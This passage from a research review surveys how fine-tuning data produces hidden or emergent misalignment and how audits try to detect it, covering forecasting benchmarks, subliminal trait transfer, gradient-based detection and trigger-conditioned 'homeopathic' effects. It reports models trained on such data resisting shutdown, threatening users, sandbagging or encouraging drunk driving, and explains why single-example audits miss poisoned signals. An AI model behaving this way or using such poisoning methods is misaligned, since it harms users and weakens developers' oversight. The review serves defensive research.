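An all-clear for one failure mode is also weak evidence about the dataset as a whole. If a dataset received an all-clear for each of the 16 failure modes and the errors were independent, all 16 would be right only about 15% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because failures tend to emerge together.

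The benchmark includes many deliberately faulty datasets, so failures may be more common in it than with ordinary data. If failures emerged in 5% of cases and the forecaster were as accurate as on the benchmark, about 11% of its warnings and about 98% of its all-clears would be correct.

### From forecasts to filtering

Chen and colleagues also used the forecasts to clean data. They gave a language model the predicted failures and the reasons for them, and had it remove the rows responsible. On a mixture with known labels, this raised the share of sandbagging rows the model caught from 2% to 21%. Part of the gain could have come from better wording, since the model caught 9% with a more neutral prompt that didn't include the forecasts.

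They then tried the method on 1,000 ordinary UltraChat rows, and it removed 244 of them. The table shows how many percentage points fine-tuning added to the rate of misaligned choices, averaged over 15 failure modes, with decreases counted as zero.

| Model | No filtering | Forecast-based filtering | Same number of random rows removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron-3 Super 120B | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
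| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |

Only the first model shows a sizeable benefit, and for GPT-4.1 removing rows at random worked better than filtering. When 10% of the rows were flattering business advice, the method had more relevant rows to remove, and filtering cut the increase by 26% for Qwen3.5-4B and 59% for Nemotron.

The benefit was even less clear in open conversation. Chen and colleagues used Petri, an Anthropic tool in which one model talks to the model under test for up to 30 turns and a judge rates how concerning the tested model's behaviour is, from 1 to 10. Across 1,500 conversations per version, GPT-4.1 averaged 2.82 before fine-tuning, 2.95 after training on the unfiltered data and 2.91 after training on the filtered data. The difference between the last two is well within the noise. After accounting for the similarity of scores within each failure mode, they could not show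 that the unfiltered data had made the model worse, so there may have been little harm for filtering to remove.

### Researchers against language models

In November 2026, Ye and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce and the University of California, Berkeley, tested readers on their collection of 6,575 datasets with unexpected effects. The collection covers eight behaviours, including threatening the user, resisting shutdown and speaking like someone from the nineteenth century.

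The data can look harmless. One dataset contains friendly cooking tips and help with arithmetic, but after training on it, a small model told someone who had drunk two glasses of wine that they could drive home. The model's average score for encouraging drunk driving, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.10 to 0.22. None of the three language models that read the whole dataset picked this behaviour from the list of eight.

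For the human study, Ye and colleagues recruited 25 machine-learning researchers and excluded four who failed an attention check. The other 21 each read eight datasets from a selection of 64 and chose which of the eight behaviours each dataset would cause. Each dataset had about 150 examples. Participants saw ten at first, could open the rest, and typically spent 2.6 minutes on a dataset.

Many datasets caused several of the eight behaviours, so an answer counted as correct if it named any behaviour the dataset caused. Under this rule, the researchers were right in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for random guessing. GPT-5.6 Sol, at a very high reasoning setting, was right in 86%. If only the behaviour each dataset was meant to cause is counted, the researchers were right in 21% of trials and the model in 57%, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

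The more generous score overstates how well both people and language models forecast. In 64 of the 82 trials where GPT-5.6 Sol missed the intended behaviour, it answered "resisting shutdown", and 44 of those answers counted as correct. This behaviour appeared after training on 43 of the 64 datasets, so someone who gave that answer every time without reading the data would have been right at least 67% of the time, more often than the researchers were. Ye and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning simply made the model being trained more willing to engage with questions about shutdown, which it had previously answered with disclaimers or stock refusals.

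The stricter score is therefore the better measure of reading, and the model also leads by a large margin on it. But its 57% is not an estimate for the whole collection, because Ye and colleagues chose the 64 datasets so that equal numbers had been identified by none, one, two and all three of a group of GPT-5.6 models. This fixed the group's average accuracy at 50%, and GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the three. The human researchers also did worse on the datasets that the models had missed, scoring 24 points above chance on those that all three models had identified and only 5 points above chance on those that none had.

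### Why the two studies disagree

GPT-5.6 Sol was near chance in one study and well above it in the other, so a difference between models cannot explain the gap. The two studies asked very different questions. Chen and colleagues asked whether a given failure would emerge at all, which depended on a threshold the forecaster did not know. Ye and colleagues told the forecaster that the dataset had an effect and asked which one it was. A forecaster with only a faint clue could therefore pick the closest option without judging whether the effect would be strong enough to cross a threshold.

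The difficulty also depends on how similar the answer options are. Drunk driving, threats and a nineteenth-century persona have little in common, so one clue can rule out most of the list. The 16 failure modes in AlignmentForecastBench overlap more, and a dataset that causes one usually causes several. A reader who spots flattery in business advice still has to work out whether the model will also become deceptive or seek power.

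The scores are not comparable either, because 86% is an accuracy on questions with several correct options, while 0.65 is an AUROC, which also depends on ranking common failures above rare ones. The models lacked the base rates they needed to do that. The test conditions also differed, since Ye and colleagues showed the models complete datasets, while Chen and colleagues showed them a tenth of the rows and asked for a probability without commentary. No researchers took the AlignmentForecastBench test, so models scoring near chance on it could still beat experts.

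An auditor with an unfamiliar dataset has no list of eight behaviours and can't be sure there is anything to find. Ye and colleagues tested something closer to this situation by asking Claude Opus 4.8 to list up to four likely effects of each dataset in the collection. One of the guesses fully matched the intended behaviour for 19% of datasets and partly matched it for 37%. For another 19%, none of the guesses matched at all. Readers may do even worse if someone has removed every visible clue. This was the case in the tests of Manipulating Data Features by Wang and colleagues, where GPT-4o detected none of the four hidden preferences.

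People who read a dataset only for harmful content can miss other features that affect misalignment. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in misalignment research, reports fine-tuning models on unusual aesthetic preferences and on a taste for toilet humour. On the standard questions, 5.9% and 4.5% of coherent answers were misaligned, similar to rates that other researchers had reported for openly harmful data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that even the length of responses can matter, which a reader looking for bad advice would be unlikely to report. Misaligned models seemed to recover after a few good examples, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. When the lengths were matched, the models could be made misaligned again and again.

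### Multiple-choice questions, unstable effects and small datasets

The decomposed forecaster learned from multiple-choice results, where a model chooses a misaligned reply from a list instead of writing one, so it may partly have learned which failures such questions detect most easily. Chen and colleagues suggest this is one reason filtering helped on their questions but not clearly in conversation. The forecaster also had to predict some tiny effects. Outside the factual datasets, 15% of the failures that emerged involved a rise of less than one percentage point. When Chen and colleagues dropped failures with a rise below two points from the test, the AUROC improved to 0.83.

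However, measuring the 16 failures separately is an advantage, because Domingues and colleagues found that models with similar overall misalignment rates can misbehave in very different ways. A forecast of a single rate would not show those differences.

Retraining can change whether a dataset counts as having an effect. Ye and colleagues retrained a small model on 540 datasets from an extended version of their collection, which covers 18 behaviours, and only 66% met the rule for inclusion again. But behaviour scores from the original and repeated runs had a correlation of 0.96, and most of the datasets that failed had started with low scores, so many of these effects probably fell below the cut-off without disappearing. Forecasters scored on yes-or-no labels can still be marked wrong because of such chance differences. It would be fairer to ask them for the size of the effect, averaged over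 several runs. Chen and colleagues checked their labels by simulating new answers from the same trained models, which changed 2.2% of the labels, but this check does not capture differences between training runs.

The extended collection also has a stricter rule for counting effects, because ordinary chat data alone had raised some behaviours above the untuned model's range. An effect must now also exceed the average for 40 models trained on random ordinary data by more than three standard deviations. The threshold in AlignmentForecastBench serves the same purpose. The human study used the original collection, so readers may have been asked to predict some effects that almost any fine-tuning would cause.

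Finally, both studies used datasets far smaller than those of a commercial chatbot, with about 150 examples in one and 1,000 in the other. A model can read all of a dataset that size, but it has to rely on samples of a larger one. The 250 or so examples that taught Tülu 3 to deny true facts were among roughly 940,000. A random sample of 200 rows would include at least one of them only about 5% of the time. An agent that can search the whole dataset could find them more easily if it had some idea of what to search for.

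## Which effects escape an audit of single examples?

An agent searching a large dataset can find the examples behind a behaviour only if they differ noticeably from the rest. Some behaviours come from a signal that is too faint to see in any one example but adds up over thousands. Others come from a combination of examples that have little effect separately. An auditor who judges examples one at a time can miss both kinds, however carefully they read.

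### A love of owls in lists of numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues told a language model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. When they fine-tuned a second copy of the model on only those lists, it became much more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. They called this effect subliminal learning. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) note in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that it also happens when the first model writes code or step-by-step reasoning, even after researchers filter out every reference to the trait.

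Traits transfer from teacher to student mainly when both start from the same weights, and the Gemini models that Google DeepMind studied did not. But this condition may apply more to number lists than to prose. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports that normal-looking text transferred a liking for Catholicism, the UK or Ronald Reagan from one family of models to another.

### Weak correlations that add up

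Two explanations appeared in 2026. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) gives the more general one. Abhishek Shetty, a co-author, lectured on the argument, and Syla and Li's notes on that lecture, also titled *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (2026), explain it step by step.

The argument starts from an observed regularity in language models. Let *s* be a system prompt, a standing instruction such as "you love owls". The log-probability of a response *y* to a prompt *x* is then roughly a dot product of two vectors:

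$$\log p(y \mid x, s) \approx \phi(s)^{\top}\psi(x, y)$$

One vector depends only on the instruction and the other only on the prompt and response. About 10,000 dimensions capture much of the pattern, which is very few compared with the number of possible texts. If ∅ stands for no instruction, then *v_s* = φ(*s*) − φ(∅) is the direction in which the instruction moves the model, and

$$\log p(y \mid x, s) - \log p(y \mid x) \approx v_s^{\top}\psi(x, y)$$

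Fine-tuning raises the total log-probability of the training responses given no system prompt, which is approximately φ(∅)ᵀΣψ(*xᵢ*, *yᵢ*). If training mostly changes φ(∅) and leaves ψ alone, it will move φ(∅) in the direction of the sum of the examples' vectors. If that sum points even slightly along *v_s*, the model will come to behave somewhat as if someone had given it the instruction.

Lists from an owl-loving teacher should meet this condition. When the teacher writes under instruction *s*, the average of log *p*(*y* | *x*, *s*) − log *p*(*y* | *x*) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its distributions of answers with and without the instruction. This divergence is positive if the instruction changes the distribution and zero otherwise. Many single lists will have a negative value, so the signal appears only in the average.

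The theory also predicts that ordinary data contains weak correlations with many behaviours that nobody intended. Aden-Ali and colleagues tested this on existing preference data. After filtering out examples directly related to the target behaviour, they still found subsets that made models prefer a particular animal, reply in a language absent from the data or adopt a different persona. The same subsets worked on models with different architectures. This is strong evidence that hidden effects don't require a teacher with a secret trait. The derivation is less secure. It assumes that ψ barely changes during training and is roughly the same for different models, which Syla and Li present as a working hypothesis.

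Long and Paulo's elephant experiment, which had no teacher, also fits the idea that small influences can add up. But shared structure can't explain its result, because the most effective numbers varied between models.

### A direction that the student copies

Blank and colleagues give a more concrete explanation, based on activations. They measured how much an instruction such as "You love cats" shifts a teacher's activations on average, compared with a neutral instruction:

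$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[a(s_{\text{trait}}, x) - a(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\big]$$

They then fine-tuned students on 10,000 number lists and measured the average shift that training caused, *v*_student. The two vectors grew more alike during training, but their cosine similarity stayed near 0.1 for students trained on lists from a teacher without the trait.

Further tests showed that the vectors help cause the transfer. Adding *v*_student to the untrained model's activations made it express the trait more often. Undoing the shift along *v*_student in the trained model removed more than half of the trait. When Blank and colleagues removed *v*_teacher from the teacher's activations while it wrote the lists, training the student on those lists had almost no effect, even though the teacher still had its instruction.

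A vector that makes a model favour cats also has side effects semantically unrelated to cats, such as making some numbers slightly more probable. Filtering the model's outputs removes mentions of cats but leaves these side effects. A student trained on the filtered outputs can lower its loss by learning the same vector, which also makes it favour cats. The side effects differ between models, which would explain why the transfer usually requires the teacher and student to start from the same model. For example, vectors from OLMo-3-7B made it harder to predict number lists written by Qwen2.5-7B.

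This account also helps predict which traits will transfer. Across 16 animals, the success of steering Qwen with *v*_teacher correlated at 0.75 with the student's later preference. Neither steering nor training on the lists could instil a love of raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs. A developer who knows the teacher's instructions could run this test before training a student.

The steering account is not settled. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* reports that students imitate a steering vector when researchers steered the teacher, but not when they prompted it. Blank and colleagues found that a vector explains most but not all of the effect in prompted teachers too. The explanations also differ on transfer between models. Prose may use structure that models share, while number lists may depend on quirks of one model. Blank and colleagues' results support this only weakly,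 because the OLMo vectors did not help predict Qwen's ordinary text either.

Whether a trait transfers also depends on how the student is trained. In Blank and colleagues' runs with plain gradient descent, a few weights with very large gradients dominated the updates, and the student learned to predict the lists without acquiring the trait. Adam rescales the steps, which let the small but consistent push along *v*_teacher build up. A low training loss therefore doesn't show whether a trait has transferred. Blank and colleagues saw no transfer when they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, but *Subliminal learning happens at every rank* disputes that low-rank training is necessary. It found that transfer grew with the rank on preference data selected by Aden-Ali and colleagues' method, so full fine-tuning isn't a reliable protection.

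### What ten thousand examples can show

A simple calculation shows why reading single examples fails and what could work instead. Suppose that an auditor has a score for how far each example pushes a model toward a trait. Scores in clean data have a standard deviation of 1, and the hidden signal raises every score in the suspect data by δ = 0.02. If the scores are bell-shaped, they separate suspect examples from clean ones with

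$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sqrt 2}\right) \approx 0.506$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That is almost pure guessing, and no better reading of single scores could improve on it. But the average of *n* independent scores has a standard error of only 1/√*n*. With 10,000 examples the standard error is 0.01, so the average lies

$$z = \delta\sqrt{n} = 0.02 \times 100 = 2$$

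standard errors above the clean level. The evidence is in the dataset, although hardly any of it is in a single row.

The result depends heavily on what the auditor can compare the data with:

| Situation, with δ = 0.02 | Standard errors above the reference |
|---|---|
| 10,000 independent scores, clean average known exactly | 2.0 |
| 100 independent scores, clean average known exactly | 0.2 |
| 10,000 scores, clean average estimated from 10,000 separate clean examples | 1.4 |
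| 10,000 scores with an average correlation of 0.001 between examples | 0.6 |
| 10,000 examples, each with a clean twin whose score correlates with it at 0.9 | 4.5 |

Even a correlation of 0.001, which templates and repeated subjects could easily produce, makes the average more than three times as uncertain. Clean twins help because subtracting one score from the other cancels most of what the pair has in common. With a correlation of ρ within pairs, the distance becomes δ√*n*/√(2(1 − ρ)).

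The reference must also match the suspect data in everything except the trait. A difference of 0.02 could just as well come from longer answers or a few more questions about birds. A larger dataset doesn't solve this, because it makes irrelevant differences easier to detect too.

The auditor also needs to know which direction to score. If they tried 1,000 unrelated directions on clean data, about 23 would lie at least two standard errors above the reference by chance. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5%, they would need a threshold of about 3.9 standard errors. The dataset would then need roughly 38,000 examples for a signal of this size to reach that threshold even on average.

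*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) presents SALVE, a method that tries to find the direction from the dataset as a whole by recovering written prompts that describe a hidden trait. On preference data selected for such a trait, the prompts reflected it, even when the effect carried over to other models. The test included the necessary comparison with prompts recovered from randomly sampled pairs. In the log-linear theory, SALVE is roughly a search for the instruction whose direction best fits the sum of the examples.

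Finding the exact direction of an effect may be harder than detecting the effect. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that demonstrations usually rely on tens of thousands of examples. It treats the student's task as recovering the teacher's steering vector from noisy evidence, where an error too small to notice easily in one gradient can dominate the final result. Correcting the gradient for curvature brought the recovered direction much closer to the true one. An auditor who averages raw gradients may need a similar correction.

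### GhostBusters

*GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, November 2026) tested whether an auditor could identify a hidden trait without knowing what to look for. It used Phantom Transfer, a testbed in which a teacher model with a strong liking for some person, country or religion answers ordinary requests. Filtering removes explicit references to the object of that liking, but a student model trained on the filtered answers still acquires it. The testbed also includes answers from a clean teacher for comparison, which makes this setup close to the most favourable row of the table.

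Their method, GradDiff, compares gradients over the suspect dataset with gradients over the clean one and looks for themes in the difference. Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), a machine-written news summary, gives the details. Gemma 3 12B was both teacher and student, and the data contained 4,000 altered responses with clean counterparts. The hidden subjects were the UK, Catholicism, Reagan and Stalin, which GradDiff labelled as British spelling, devotional language, US politics and Soviet history, respectively. A similar method based on activations gave labels less clearly related to the subjects.

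That is a real success, since GradDiff was not given the subject. But a theme doesn't show how the dataset changes a model's behaviour, so an auditor would still have to turn the theme into test prompts and measure the trained model's answers. An auditor who learned that a dataset leaned toward British spelling might correct the spelling and never test how the model answers questions about Britain.

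Rosser and colleagues also tried to remove the trait once they knew what it was. According to Barlark, the student mentioned the target 63% of the time before any change. Each method then chose 1% of the altered responses to be replaced with their clean counterparts, and the table shows the resulting rates.

| How the 1% was chosen | Mentions of the target (%) |
|---|---|
| At random | 61 |
| LLM judge | 54 |
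| MAGIC, which differentiates through the training run | 37 |
| SwapMagic, a new method for replacements | 31 |

Changing one response in a hundred could halve an effect spread over all of them, and the calculation with scores suggests why. Removing the highest-scoring 1% of a bell-shaped distribution lowers its average by about 0.027, more than the hidden shift of 0.02. Most of those examples score highly by chance, not because the teacher's trait affected them more, so a high score does not show that an example carries the effect. An auditor can therefore cancel an aggregate effect without being able to say which examples carry it.

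Replacing responses generally worked better than dropping them, as it did for Gemini's date confusion. Replacing randomly chosen responses also helped, so some of the benefit came simply from adding clean data.

Rosser and colleagues call the testbed unrealistically favourable, and the methods were slow and expensive to run. A developer with a purchased dataset would rarely have a clean answer to every prompt from an otherwise identical teacher. Without these answers, the comparison would mix the hidden trait with every other difference between the two sources.

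### When clean data brings out a behaviour

Averaging assumes that each example has a fixed effect on the model, whatever else is in the dataset. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes cases where this is false. A set of altered examples had little effect on its own, but it taught a model a conditional behaviour once it was diluted with ordinary examples of the same kind.

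In every case, the altered examples shared a feature (the trigger) that the clean ones lacked, such as a user's name. The behaviour then appeared mainly when the trigger was present. The first three rows are for the language model Qwen3-8B and the last is for a small image classifier. The percentages were measured with the trigger present.

| Training data | Behaviour counted | Altered examples alone | With clean examples |
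|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists | Answers in German | 0 | 72.0 |
| Bird names no longer in use | Adopts a 19th-century persona | 8.1 | 71.9 |
| Answers that exploit a grading rule | Misaligned answers | 6.7 | 15.7 |
| Handwritten digits | Chooses one particular wrong digit | 9.8 | 60.5 |

Without the trigger, the German answers never appeared and the wrong digit appeared at most 0.3% of the time. Under an ordinary assistant prompt, misalignment also stayed close to the untrained model's rate, so a standard safety test would have missed it. The misalignment effect is the smallest, and it is measured by each run's highest rate during training, which tends to exaggerate it. In that experiment, clean examples replaced altered ones, so the model became more misaligned after seeing fewer altered examples.

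Longer training does not explain the effect. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on only the altered number lists for as many steps as the largest mixture took, and it never answered in German. Extra data alone does not explain the effect either, since adding other kinds of digits to the image data lowered the error rate to 6.2%.

These results seem to conflict with earlier work, in which drawing a quarter of the data from an unbiased teacher almost stopped subliminal learning. The trigger probably explains the difference. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from every example in nine versions of the German experiment, the rate fell to zero in all nine. The results also go further than those on diluted insecure code, where training without clean data already misaligned the model and adding clean data only narrowed the range of prompts that revealed the misalignment.

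### The recipe and the cook

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a regression model. As an analogy, suppose that someone tastes 100 soups, all made from the same recipe by the same cook, and finds them all too salty. The cause could be the recipe or the cook, and the taster can't tell which from the soups alone. A taster who tends to blame recipes will blame this one and expect the cook's next cake to be fine.

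Now other cooks make the same recipe, and their soups are not salty. The taster has learned nothing new about the first cook directly, but can no longer blame the recipe. So the taster blames the first cook instead and starts to worry about the cake.

In the model, *t* is the blame on the recipe and *g* the blame on the cook. With *n_s* salty soups and *n_m* mild ones, the taster chooses *t* and *g* to minimise

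$$n_s(1 - t - g)^2 + n_m t^2 + a t^2 + c g^2$$

The first term asks the two kinds of blame to add up to 1 for the salty soups, and the second asks the recipe alone to predict no saltiness for the mild ones. The last two are penalties for assigning blame at all. Setting the derivatives to zero gives *n_s*(1 − *t* − *g*) = (*a* + *n_m*)*t* = *cg*, and therefore

$$g = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_s} + \dfrac{c}{a + n_m}}$$

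For a language model, the recipe stands for the training task, the cook for the trigger, and the cake for an unrelated question that contains the trigger. Clarke and colleagues assume that *c* is much larger than *a*, because a task affects far more of the model's input than a name does. An adjustment tied to the task can then fit the data while being smaller than one tied to the name. They also multiply *n_m* by a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how closely the clean examples resemble the altered task.

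With *a* = 1 and *c* = 30, in the same proportion as in Clarke and colleagues' illustration, *g* is 0.03 for 100 salty soups and no mild ones. Adding 100 mild soups raises *g* to 0.63, and adding 2,000 instead raises it to 0.76. The model also reproduces the need for a trigger and for a minimum number of altered examples. It does not explain why a large enough altered set sometimes taught the behaviour without clean data, as with Gemma-3-4b, and it omits the optimiser, which made a large difference in practice. Clarke and colleagues treat the model as a simplified hypothesis, and the constants were not measured.

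### Why adding up the effects fails

The salty soups alone raise *g* by 0.03, and the mild soups alone leave it at zero. If these effects were additive, all the soups together would raise *g* by 0.03. They raise it by 0.76, so almost all of the increase comes from combining them.

Influence scores have the same problem. *g* rises at a rate of *cg*²/*n_s*² per extra salty soup. This rate is about 0.000003 with no mild soups and 0.0017 with 2,000, so adding the mild soups makes an identical salty example about 570 times as influential. An auditor who calculated influence on the suspect subset alone would find almost none.

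Scores calculated on the full mixture correctly give the effect of removing one soup, but their sum still badly underestimates the effect of removing a group. The scores of all 100 salty soups add up to a predicted fall in *g* of 0.17, but removing them actually lowers it by 0.76. For the 2,000 mild soups, the predicted fall is 0.009 and the true one is 0.73. Each mild soup seems irrelevant because the others are already enough to clear the recipe. Removing data in stages and recalculating the scores would eventually reveal this, but an auditor who sees scores so close to zero has little reason to start.

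A retraining check can also miss the effect if the auditor mixes the suspect examples with the wrong data. When Clarke and colleagues mixed them with general instruction data instead of clean examples of the same kind, the German answers disappeared and the old-fashioned persona almost never appeared. A developer who tests a purchased dataset alone, or mixed with a standard chat collection, could therefore approve it and still get the behaviour after combining it with similar data from another supplier.

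Ordinary post-training data meets some of the conditions for this effect, since developers assemble it from collections that often have their own templates and system prompts. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising such markers before mixing sources, but have not tested this. They also have not shown the effect in unaltered data, and their language-model experiments used only two small models, mostly with LoRA.

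A developer cannot test every combination, because 20 collections can form more than a million mixtures, but needs to test only the one that will train the model. The trial run should use that mixture, and the test prompts should include the names, templates and system prompts that distinguish one collection from another.
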